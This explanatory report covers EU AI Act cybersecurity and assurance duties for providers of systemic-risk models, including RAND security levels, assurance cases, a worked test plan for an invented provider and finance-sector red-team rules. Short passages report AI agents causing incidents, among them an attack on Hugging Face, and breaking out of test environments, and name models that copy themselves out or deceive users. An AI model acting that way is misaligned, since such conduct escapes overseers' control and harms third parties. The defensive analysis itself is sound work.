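# Security testing and assurance for providers of systemic-risk AI models in the EU

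## What the EU asks providers to prove about their security

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems, the finished products that people use. A smaller part concerns the models inside those products and places its heaviest duties on the few companies that supply the most capable models.

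One of those duties is cybersecurity. A provider, meaning a company that develops such a model (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market, must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. In practice, the most important thing to protect is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. A separate task, usually called security assurance, is to establish justified confidence, based on evidence, that the protection can withstand the attackers it has to withstand.

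The Act has a single line on this subject. The voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 adds less than a page on assurance. Neither specifies a certificate or audit standard that would be sufficient proof. Providers and the officials who assess their evidence therefore have little text to work from, so its exact wording matters.

### Which models carry systemic risk

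The duty covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however it reaches the market. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

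High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard shifts as models improve and is hard to apply, so lawmakers added a computing threshold in Article 51. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The provider must then notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

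Theft can create systemic risk because it bypasses the safeguards a provider uses to prevent misuse. A provider can train its model to refuse requests for help with a chemical weapon, filter what users type and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Someone with a stolen copy of the weights faces no filter or account ban, and can retrain the model to remove the refusals. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* therefore lists weak infrastructure security and a model's vulnerability to theft among the sources of systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts led the drafting of this chapter, the only one of the three that is relevant here ("the Code" from now on).

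### Article 55 and the ways to satisfy it

Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and, under point (d), "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. Point (d) does not define "adequate", list specific measures or mention testing.

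The second paragraph of the article is about proof, and it ranks the ways of showing compliance.

A harmonised standard, which the European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request, carries the most weight. A provider that complies with one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the regulator starts by assuming that the provider has met the duty as far as the standard covers it. No harmonised standard covers these duties yet.

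Until a standard appears, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Relying on a code creates no legal presumption of compliance, so no provider, signatory or not, currently has a legal presumption that its model security is good enough. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses case by case.

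The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, changed none of this. It left Article 55 as it was and rewrote a paragraph of Article 56, on codes of practice. The Commission must now assess whether a code covers the duties in Article 55, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states, and must publish the result. A favourable assessment means the code's text is fit for purpose, but it does not establish whether a particular company does what the code describes.

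The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then. Enforcement began a year later. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, then gained powers to request documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

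### The Code's status, and who signed it

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the Commission promises signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty than other routes offer. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were also expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

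Signing the Code does not establish that a provider complies with the Act. Its statement of objectives warns that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". In a statement that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, reproduces beside the text, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs write that the chapter specifies "a way of complying" with one subset of the duties. A signatory that carries out every measure in the Code has a good argument that it complies, but the AI Office can still disagree.

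Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Commission's AI Code (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI was listed separately because it had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would not sign, was not on the list, and neither were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

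The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies have to do the work that the rest of the Code describes. The Commission says that the chapter is relevant to a "small number" of providers, and under its *General FAQ*, companies with no systemic-risk model and no plans for one may sign it too. Several of the smaller signatories probably fall in that group.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code does not release it from Article 55(1)(d). If it places a systemic-risk model on the EU market, it must provide the same adequate protection as the signatories and persuade the Commission with evidence it designs itself. Officials will probably still compare that evidence with what the signatories agreed to do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure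 their models, and thought it might shape norms outside Europe.

### Commitment 6: what signatories promise to protect

The Code turns point (d) into Commitment 6, under which signatories commit to an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for their models and physical infrastructure, so that the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft are acceptable. What counts as adequate therefore depends on how much harm a stolen model could do and on the provider's own criteria for acceptable risk.

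Under Measure 6.1, a signatory defines a Security Goal, which states which attackers its protection is meant to withstand. Under Measure 6.2, it puts in place security measures that meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4 of the Code, and may phase them in as the model becomes more capable. The appendix has five parts: general security, protection of stored weights, control of the software interfaces that access them, insider threats, and assurance. Each part pairs a mitigation objective with a default measure for achieving it. A signatory may use a different measure that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its model report to the AI Office.

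The commitment exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is free. But the drafters did not specify who makes the comparison or which tests to use, and "inferior" is hard to judge when one model is better at biology and the other at code. Article 55(1)(d) contains no such exemption, so an exempt signatory still owes adequate protection under the statute, even if "adequate" then requires much less.

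The commitment to protect a model's weights lasts until the provider makes them public or securely deletes them. A provider that takes a model off the market but keeps the weights in an archive still has to protect them.

The starting point of the duty is more contentious. Signatories commit to protection along "the entire model lifecycle", which the drafters take to include development before a model goes on the market, and part of Appendix 4 deals with unreleased weights. The statute is narrower, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But a provider does not necessarily avoid the duty by keeping a model for its own use. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own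 system and puts that system into service, and the exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk.

The question of whether the Act covers unreleased models came up in October 2026, when the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents that their AI agents had caused, including an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that some lawyers thought the Act did not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market. That answer fits an agent that breaks out better than it fits the case that worries security people most, in which an intruder quietly copies an unreleased model and nothing visible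 happens in the EU for months. Signatories have promised to guard against such theft, but it is unsettled whether the AI Office could enforce that promise before release, because the office enforces the Act rather than the promise itself.

### The seven objectives of Appendix 4.5

Under the last part of the appendix, signatories "will obtain assurance that their security mitigations meet the Security Goal" by pursuing seven objectives. The right-hand column gives the wording that determines how much work is required.

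| Mitigation objective | Default measure | Words that set how much or how often |
|---|---|---|
| Independent external validation that security measures work, if internal expertise is inadequate | Independent external security reviews | "regular"; "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks" |
| Validation of network and physical access management, and identification of security gaps | Red-teaming | "frequent"; "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks" |
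| Validation of network software integrity | Competitive bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for finding flaws in public-facing endpoints | "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks" |
| Validation of measures against insider threats | Personnel integrity testing | "periodic" |
| Easier reporting of security issues | Secure channels through which third parties can report them | None |
| Detection of suspicious or malicious activity | Endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, intrusion detection systems, or both | "all networks and devices" |
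| Timely and effective response to malicious activity | A security team that monitors EDR alerts and handles incidents, response and recovery | "timely and effective" |

The first four rows are about checking defences, and the other three are mostly about running them. Having an alarm system, for example, is weak evidence that it would catch a capable intruder. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from reviews, red-teaming, bug bounties and staff testing.

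The chapter never uses the term "penetration test", which is surprising because such tests are a standard part of ordinary corporate security. A penetration test is an agreed attack on named systems to find exploitable weaknesses. A provider could present one as part of its red-teaming or as an alternative measure. The second argument would need care, because the relevant objective includes physical access, and a test limited to the network would not check whether an intruder could enter the data centre.

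In the first row, external validation is an objective only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the signatory judges its own expertise. A company with a large, well-paid security team can conclude in good faith that it needs no external validation. This falls some way short of the independence a sceptical reader would want.

The Code does not define "regular", "frequent" or "periodic". Its glossary defines "appropriate" only in very general terms, as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The recitals add that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art. Best practice is whatever providers of systemic-risk models accept as working best, and the state of the art is the forefront beyond it. These definitions name no outside standard, so providers are judged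 partly by what a handful of competitors regard as normal.

Appendix 4.3 requires signatories to check at least every six months who has authorised access to interfaces to the model weights. For red-teaming, the only stated interval is "frequent", so a provider that tests once a year and one that tests every month can both claim to have met the requirement.

Commitment 8 of the Code, which covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk, also deals with assurance. Signatories must assign someone to provide the board, or a similar supervisory body, with internal and, "as appropriate", external assurance that the company handles systemic risk adequately. This includes security measures, so the results of the tests in the table should reach board level. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives guidance on interpreting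 this commitment, including a detailed checklist for allocating the responsibilities.

### Testing the model, testing the company, certifying against a standard

People often confuse these activities, partly because they share a vocabulary.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, not whether an outsider could steal its weights. Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act and Appendix 3 of the Code cover these evaluations. Evaluators might measure whether a model helps a novice plan a biological attack or whether it deceives its users, and they try hard to draw out its full abilities. The Code asks for evaluators with relevant qualifications and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It makes independent external evaluators the default, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for providers that search for evaluators and find none.

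Security testing targets the company, including its staff, networks, software and buildings. A typical finding is a route from one deceived employee to the server that stores the model weights. This testing helps providers meet Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act and Appendix 4.5 of the Code, which has no equivalent of the qualifications or the 20 days that the Code specifies for model evaluations.

Much of the confusion comes from the term "red-teaming", which has two uses. In Measure 3.2 it is a method of model evaluation, in which people attack the model with hostile prompts. In Appendix 4.5 it is a way to validate network and physical access. The glossary does not define it for either use. When a provider announces that it red-teamed a model for weeks before release, readers therefore need to know what the testers attacked. If they attacked only the model, the announcement is no evidence of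 how well the provider protects the model from theft.

The two kinds of test depend on each other. Signatories must take a model's current and expected capabilities into account when they set the Security Goal, so a poor evaluation can lead to a goal that is too low. Evaluations also create security risks, because evaluators may need deeper access to the model than ordinary users get, and a capable model may attack targets outside the test. The Code asks for security measures around evaluators' access and lists sandboxes (isolated environments) among the protections against a model copying itself out.

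In certification, an accredited body checks something, usually a company's procedures within a scope that the company has declared, against a published standard and formally states that it conforms. The certifier may review reports of earlier attacks without carrying one out. Under Article 55(2), only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity, so a certificate against any other standard can serve only as supporting evidence. The Code's recitals acknowledge that signatories may be able to rely on international standards to the extent that these cover its provisions, and the report on each model must describe how far the security measures align with such standards.

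## Turning a security goal into claims that can be tested

A provider has to decide what claim a test, review or certificate should support before paying for it. Appendix 4.5 refers back to the Security Goal, which names the attackers that the provider's protection should withstand. A goal that only names attackers can't serve as the claim, because no test result could show that the provider had failed to meet it.

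Suppose a provider's entire security goal is "We protect our models against organised criminal groups." One tester steals a laptop that holds half the training code. Another opens a connection to the server that stores the weights, and the security team cuts it off after a minute. The provider can deny that either test disproved the goal, because it never specified what the criminals must not get or how far they may go. A year without incidents would not prove that the provider met the goal either, since it may not know whether any group tried. Two companies could adopt the same goal, test entirely different things and both report success.

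The Code specifies how strong some of the attackers are. In its glossary, Samwald and colleagues define "non-state external threats" as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation. They already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company. Insider threats include disgruntled employees, planted industrial spies, accidental leaks and models that copy themselves out. Under the glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, so every Security Goal has to cover both groups. A provider can work out from these definitions how capable its testers must be, but not what the testers would have to achieve to show that the protection had failed.

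### Assets, routes and outcomes

To make a security goal testable, the provider has to specify what it is protecting, how an attacker might reach it and what would count as a loss.

A model's weights are rarely one file in one place. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, lists five environments in which a developer may have to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public interface, and machines that another organisation runs on its own premises. A model that has not reached the market can already be in the first three. It also exists in several versions, and a thief would most want the one with the fewest safety measures, which researchers keep for testing. A claim should therefore specify the versions, environments and decryption keys it covers.

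RAND's researchers compiled 38 routes for stealing weights, in nine groups. They include unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. The experts RAND consulted judged eight of the 38 to be probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a provider making a claim about a criminal group has at most 30 to consider. Heavy investment against one group of routes does not make up for a gap in another, because a thief needs only one route that works. The overall claim therefore holds only if the claim about every route holds.

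Outcomes need to be defined just as precisely. Commitment 6 covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, which are different events. An intruder may, for example, read part of a model without copying it out. Frontier models take up terabytes, so limiting outgoing data can slow theft. If a two-terabyte model sits behind an interface that lets out at most one gigabyte a day, an attacker could extract about 180 gigabytes, or 9 per cent, in six months. A tester can try to break the claim that "nobody can take more than a tenth of the weights through this interface in six months". Some of RAND's experts thought limits of this kind extremely useful and others thought them ineffective, which is a good reason to test a limit instead of just listing it.

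The claim also needs to state the period it covers. RAND's feasibility estimates are for a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. So a provider could be right that any single attack will probably fail and still have its weights stolen within the year.

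### The assurance case

Engineers in safety-critical industries such as nuclear power and rail organise claims like these in a standard form called an assurance case (or a safety case, when the claim is about safety). It contains a claim, an argument for why certain facts would establish the claim, and evidence for those facts. A good assurance case also sets out its known gaps.

The argument is the part that companies most easily skip. A provider can hand over a penetration test, a certificate and a list of security products without explaining why together they would stop a criminal group from copying the weights. Writing the argument down exposes its weak points. For example, an argument that covers each attack route in turn depends on a complete list of routes. The list is never quite complete, and RAND assumes that there are attacks security experts do not yet know about. This incompleteness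 belongs among the known gaps, along with anything the testers were not allowed to touch.

The Code does not use the term "assurance case", but it contains most of the pieces. Under Measure 7.3, signatories must describe their Security Goal, their security measures and how the measures meet the goal, which amounts to a claim, some evidence and an argument. Measure 7.2 adds the foreseeable conditions under which the justification for accepting a model's systemic risks would no longer hold. The Code's requirements are weakest on known gaps. Signatories must describe the limitations of their safety measures, such as training a model to refuse requests, but the parallel paragraph on security measures does not require this. A provider could therefore describe every defence accurately without disclosing that it never checked one of its suppliers.

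A careful provider will include its gaps anyway. Under Measure 4.1, its decision that the risk is acceptable must include a safety margin that allows for attackers getting around its security measures, and it cannot size that margin without knowing where the measures are weak. Known gaps also matter more to an outside reader than they would in an industry with an audit standard, because the provider sets its own criteria and the reader has to judge from the case itself how demanding they are.

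### The default measure or an equivalent

Measure 6.2 lets a signatory replace any default in Appendix 4 with an equivalent. Adopting every default is not enough, because the signatory must meet the Security Goal and the appendix covers only part of what that requires.

Some substitutions are easy to defend. For example, one default measure is a policy on the use of removable media such as USB sticks. Physically disabling the USB ports is a stronger protection than a policy, and a tester can confirm that they are disabled by plugging in a device.

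Confidential computing is a harder case. It processes data inside a protected part of the chip, so even someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read it. It is the default for preventing unauthorised access to the weights while a model is running. In mid-2024 RAND considered it a major improvement that was not yet ready for production, so a provider might reasonably have chosen an alternative, such as isolated machines on which two people must approve every login.

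To show that isolation is equivalent to the default, the provider should first identify the attacker the default would stop, in this case a rogue administrator or an intruder with an administrator's powers. It can then give a tester those powers on one of the isolated machines and ask them to extract the weights. If the tester can read the weights from memory, the isolation does not stop that attacker, however well it keeps outsiders away. The provider may reasonably reply that nobody gets such powers without a second person's approval. Its claim then depends on the approval step, so it has to test whether one person can get around that step.

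An alternative measure should be judged against what the default measure would achieve in the same company. Some of the objectives use the word "prevention", which no measure fully delivers, and requiring full prevention only of alternatives would penalise anyone who tried something new. The recitals also support this comparison, since they favour alternatives with "equal or superior" results.

Two features of the text weaken this check. A provider that adopts the default can satisfy that line without showing that it installed it well, while a provider with a better idea has to write a justification. Several defaults, including confidential computing, also apply only "as appropriate". A signatory that skips confidential computing can say that it was not appropriate, so it has not deviated and does not have to justify an alternative. Readers of such a report should look for the missing argument.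 One place it might appear is the record that signatories keep under Measure 10.1 of why they chose the practices they rely on.

### Why each claim needs a model and a date

Signatories may phase in their protection as models become more capable, so the claim "our weights are secure against criminal groups" may be true of one model but not its successor.

The Framework, the provider's standing account of how it manages systemic risk, sets out capability tiers and outlines the security measures the provider would need at each. A claim can refer to these tiers by stating which model it covers, the model's tier, and which measures were in place on a given date. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether a test from March covered the model that finished training in September, or whether the measures described were already running or only planned.

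A provider that strengthens security in stages needs the defences for each capability tier working before a model reaches that tier. A model gains abilities during training, while snapshots of its weights already exist, and later improvements do not protect a snapshot that has already been stolen. RAND warns that some measures at its higher security levels may take years to put in place, and advises organisations in a hurry to start on those in parallel with simpler ones. Because the Security Goal must also reflect expected capabilities, a provider planning a much stronger model next year should already be able to say which claims it will need then and whether it can support them in time.

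### RAND's levels as a scale of claims

Providers can base their claims on published security levels. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five, SL1 to SL5, each tied to a class of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. They are based on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The figures in the second column below come from the attacker definitions, as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

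| Level | Attacker | What the level claims | Testing that RAND adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely to stop amateurs | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely to stop most opportunistic professional attacks | External reviews; bug bounties |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Likely to stop criminal syndicates and insiders | Ongoing penetration tests, including of buildings; well-funded red-teaming by an elite outside team |
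| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Likely to stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Automated and manual attempts to extract the weights |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | "Could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A search for vulnerabilities that nobody has yet reported |

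Confidence falls as the levels rise. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, however, describes SL5 facilities that developers could build with proven technology to run trained models, if they accepted limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

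Each level contains two claims. The definition says that the system will probably stop a certain attacker, and the benchmark lists the measures that RAND's researchers estimated to be the minimum for that. A provider can complete the benchmark for SL3 without anyone having checked whether ten professionals could still get in, so "we meet SL3" is ambiguous unless the provider says which claim it means. The provider should also say what it is protecting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues now use separate scales for weights and for algorithmic insights (the techniques behind a model), and note that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on one and level 2 on the other.

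RAND's researchers offer the benchmarks for its security levels for information only and call them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A separate RAND study, of how high-risk sectors such as nuclear power and health care enforce security rules, identifies four foundations of a working regime: capable institutions, security requirements, verification of compliance and enforcement. The levels provide only a draft of the security requirements. Some groups have started to build standards on them, but for now a company that announces a level has assessed itself. Outsiders also mostly have to guess which level a company has reached. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but added that none of this was publicly stated.

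The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2025), published in March 2025, would have committed signatories to "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and to higher goals such as SL4 or SL5. The final text, published in July, dropped this requirement and mentions the RAND report only as an example of guidance with which a provider can compare its measures. It also dropped the explicit commitment to protect associated assets such as training code and algorithmic insights.

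The final Code still uses the attacker from SL3, though. The glossary describes ten professionals with several months and EUR 1 million, which is RAND's definition with the currency changed, and its insiders are the other half of the same category. The Code therefore still sets a minimum, defined by a type of attacker instead of a security level. Providers decide what to protect against above that minimum, and their most important decision is whether to count foreign intelligence services among the "other expected threat actors". It is hard to see how a company with one of the world's most capable models could fail to expect them. A provider that leaves them out should have to explain why.

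The defaults in Appendix 4 do not match any single RAND level. For example, they include multi-factor authentication, which RAND introduces at SL1, but also confidential computing and integrity tests of staff, which it introduces only at SL4. A signatory that has carried out the whole appendix therefore cannot tell from that which RAND level it meets.

### A worked example

Corvane, an invented provider, has a model called C3 that it has not released. Its security chief wants to tell the board that an organised criminal group cannot copy the weights. After some rewriting, the claim reads:

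*Between 1 November 2026 and 30 April 2027, a group of ten experienced professionals with EUR 1 million and no access at the start cannot take more than a tenth of the weights of any version of C3 from any system that holds them.*

A group that has no access "at the start" can buy some later, and RAND lists bribery and extortion among the routes, so Corvane cannot leave its own staff out of a claim about outsiders. Corvane chose the "tenth" itself and should be ready to defend it. If a partial copy of C3 would be useful to a thief, the figure is too high.

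Corvane makes a worthless decoy file of the same size and format as the real weights and stores it under the same protection, so that the tests don't put the real file at risk. Each sub-claim has an owner, who must fix the problem if the sub-claim turns out to be false.

| Sub-claim | Test | Evidence that would refute it | Owner | Result due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvane's register lists every copy of C3 | Search all storage, backups, cloud accounts and staff devices without using the register | One copy that is missing from the register | Head of infrastructure | 13 November 2026 |
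| Outsiders cannot reach a system that holds the weights | An outside team attacks over the internet and the office network | A tester opens a session on any such system | Head of network security | 29 January 2027 |
| A stolen researcher's account is not enough to export the weights | Testers get a working account and laptop, and try to export the decoy | More than a tenth of the decoy leaves Corvane's systems | Head of access management | 18 December 2026 |
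| No employee can export the weights alone | An employee with the widest access tries it, with the board's permission | The export starts without a second person's approval | Head of insider risk | 18 December 2026 |
| Intruders cannot remove the weights from a data centre | Testers try to enter each site and take a marked drive | A tester touches the servers or leaves with the drive | Head of physical security | 26 February 2027 |
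| The security team stops a bulk transfer in time | Unannounced transfers of the decoy by several routes | A transfer passes a tenth before anyone cuts it off | Head of incident response | 26 February 2027 |

The argument connecting the rows matters as much as the rows themselves. Four of them close off routes, and the last is a second line of defence in case one of those routes is open. The register comes first because the other rows depend on it. If it misses a copy, every later test may have covered the wrong machines.

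The table leaves out suppliers. RAND counts vendors with access to information, purchased equipment and outside code as routes to the weights, and Corvane has tested none of them. None of its tests will last as long as the attackers in its claim could spend, either. Corvane records both as known gaps in the case, with the name of whoever decided to accept them. Its first results arrive in mid-November and some not until late February, so on 1 November it can tell its board what it intends to show, but not yet that the claim is true.

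### A claim that cannot fail, and a test that misses

An early draft of Corvane's table included the row "Access to the weights is appropriately restricted, in line with best practice." No test could refute this claim. If a tester got in, Corvane could reply that access was still restricted, just not perfectly. If 400 people could read the weights, it could reply that its competitors were no better. That reply would have some merit, because the Code defines best practice as what providers themselves accept as best. Corvane replaced the row with the claim that no more than 25 named people can read the weights without going through the restricted interface, which a tester could refute by finding a 26th. Whether 25 is low enough is a separate question, on which experts also disagree. Some of those who spoke to RAND wanted the number in the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary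 or unworkable.

The other mistake is harder to spot because the test itself can be excellent. Suppose Corvane had skipped the search for copies and hired a strong team to attack the server where C3 is officially stored. After six weeks the team gives up and truthfully reports that it could not obtain the weights. But three months earlier, a researcher had copied C3 to a separate cluster for an experiment, and anyone in the research department can log in there. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate route to theft and notes that a single one can undo otherwise comprehensive security. The testers never saw the cluster because it was not on the list of targets Corvane gave them. If Corvane had asked them to get the weights from anywhere they could, they might have found the cluster in a day.

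A test can also fail to check the claim if the testers don't match the attacker it describes. Two testers working for three weeks put in six weeks of work, while ten criminals working for four months put in about 170. If the testers fail, that is weak evidence that the criminals would fail too. The criminals also have tools and infrastructure that they bought long ago and that do not count toward the EUR 1 million. A provider can narrow the difference by giving its testers a head start, such as the system's design documents, its source code and a working staff account. RAND includes access to design and code in its SL3 testing.

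Before testing begins, Corvane and its testers should agree on what would refute each sub-claim. If Corvane waits until after the tests, it will be tempted to decide that the results don't quite refute the sub-claim, whatever they are.

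## Penetration tests and red-team exercises against the company

Objective (2) of Appendix 4.5 sets signatories two different tasks, which are to validate their network and physical access controls and to find gaps in their security, by default through "frequent red-teaming".

Validation means checking controls that the provider already knows it has. Samwald and colleagues list many of them elsewhere in Appendix 4. For example, every device should identify itself before joining the network, guests should have a separate network, and only people who need to be in a data centre should get in. A tester can try to get past each control on the list. Finding gaps means looking for what the provider has overlooked, such as the forgotten research cluster at Corvane, the invented provider.

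An ordinary penetration test suits validation. The testers know which systems to examine, don't have to hide, and can report many weaknesses in a few weeks. But the European Central Bank's red-teaming handbook, the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), points out that such tests often look at a single system and don't assess a targeted attack on a whole organisation, including its people and processes. A provider could confirm that every server is sound without learning that its helpdesk issues new passwords too readily. A red team would be more likely to find that out because it chooses its own route to a goal, but once it has found one way in, it has little reason to look for others.

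A provider therefore needs both penetration tests and red-team exercises. It makes sense to run the penetration tests first, because they can find basic flaws such as unpatched servers at lower cost than an elite red team.

### How EU finance tests its largest firms

The Code contains no procedure for a red-team exercise, but EU financial law does. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied since January 2025. Article 26 requires certain financial firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", which is a red-team exercise despite its name. According to the definition quoted in FMA's *DORA*, a page by Austria's financial regulator, the test "mimics the tactics, techniques and procedures of real-life threat actors" against a firm's critical live systems.

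*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the binding details and closely follows the ECB's older TIBER-EU framework. The euro area's central banks updated TIBER-EU to match DORA (ECB, *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA*, 2025). Where the texts differ, DORA and its technical standards take precedence, according to an ECB supervisory guide (2025).

Firms whose failure would do wide damage must run these tests. The regulation covers systemically important banks, payment firms that handled more than EUR 150 billion in each of the past two years, central securities depositories, clearing houses, and the largest trading venues and insurers. An authority can excuse a firm on the list if its risk doesn't justify a test, and can require other kinds of financial firm to run one. Officials have similar discretion in applying the AI Act's computing threshold.

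The law, as quoted in Cyberday's *Article 26*, requires the tests at least every three years, though the authority may ask for them more or less often. The ECB treats three years as normal because the tests are expensive. Each test also takes a long time. The table shows the steps under TIBER-EU and the role of the test manager, an official the authority assigns to the test.

| Step | Time | What the test manager does |
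|---|---|---|
| Preparation: scope, risk assessment, hiring | Up to 6 months | Validates the scope and the team running the test; can object to the testers |
| Threat intelligence | About 4 to 6 weeks | Approves the report |
| Attack plan | About 2 to 3 weeks | Approves the plan |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | Attends weekly updates; approves any help for the testers |
| Reports by attackers and defenders, and joint review | Up to 10 weeks | Assesses both reports |
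| Summary and repair plan | Up to 8 weeks after that assessment | Approves the summary; the authority then attests the test |

A test that uses all of these allowances lasts about 15 months.

### Threat intelligence and scope

The exercise starts with research into who would attack the company and how. Under DORA, an outside firm must do this research, even when the testers are employees. The firm's report profiles the likely attackers and describes what they could learn about the company, such as leaked passwords, exposed software, staff posts online and, where relevant, ways into the premises.

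The research is useful even though skipping it could save money and the provider's Security Goal already names the attackers. The Code defines a criminal group only by its size, budget and time, and without further guidance, testers will tend to do what they are best at. An outside report also makes it harder for the provider to choose an attacker it knows it can beat.

The main weakness of threat intelligence is that it describes past attacks. TIBER-EU requires at least three scenarios and allows one of them to use methods that nobody has seen yet. An AI developer should probably use that option, because the record of attacks on model weights is much shorter than the record of attacks on banks.

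The scope then sets the testers' targets. A bank lists its critical functions and the systems that support them, and must explain why it leaves any function out. For each system it sets at least one "flag", an objective for the testers to achieve. Its board should approve the list. To reach the flags, testers may use any part of the bank's IT infrastructure.

For Corvane, the flag should be "the weights of C3, wherever they are", so that forgotten copies, like the one on the research cluster, are in scope. Corvane's decoy file stands in for the weights only on systems Corvane knows about, so a forgotten copy would contain the real weights. The testers therefore need instructions to stop if they find one, record that they could have opened the file, and tell Corvane the same day.

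### Rules of engagement

Before the exercise, the company and its testers agree in writing on what the testers may do. TIBER-EU contracts should forbid bribery, threats, blackmail, unauthorised destruction of equipment and attacks on systems outside the scope. These limits are sensible, but they exclude some methods a criminal group would use.

One choice is whether to attack the live network or a replica. DORA requires testing on live systems. A live network includes real staff, old accounts and forgotten machines that a replica may leave out. But the ECB warns that live tests can crash systems, interrupt services and expose data. At an AI developer, a tester might also halt a long training run or gain access to real model weights. The developer could search for weaknesses on the live network and use a replica for anything likely to cause damage, such as attempts to break the isolation around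 the machines that run the model.

The company must also decide who knows about the test. In finance, only a small "control team" inside the firm knows, and the defenders, called the blue team, do not. The European Commission reasons that staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual, which would change the result. An announced test is better for checking many controls quickly, because engineers can answer questions and point the testers to the parts they worry about.

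Because the exercise is kept secret from the defenders, they may believe the attack is real and call the police or alert other companies. The control team therefore includes people at the top of the incident-reporting chain, who can stop an alarm before it goes outside the company. This means the exercise can show whether an alarm reaches the top, but not how well the company would then work with the police or its suppliers.

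Testers can be employees or outsiders. Employees cost less, can start sooner and know where monitoring is weak. But they may overlook problems an outsider would notice, and may hesitate to embarrass colleagues. The largest banks, which the ECB supervises directly, must use external testers. According to the FMA, other firms that use their own employees must bring in outsiders for every third test. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal.

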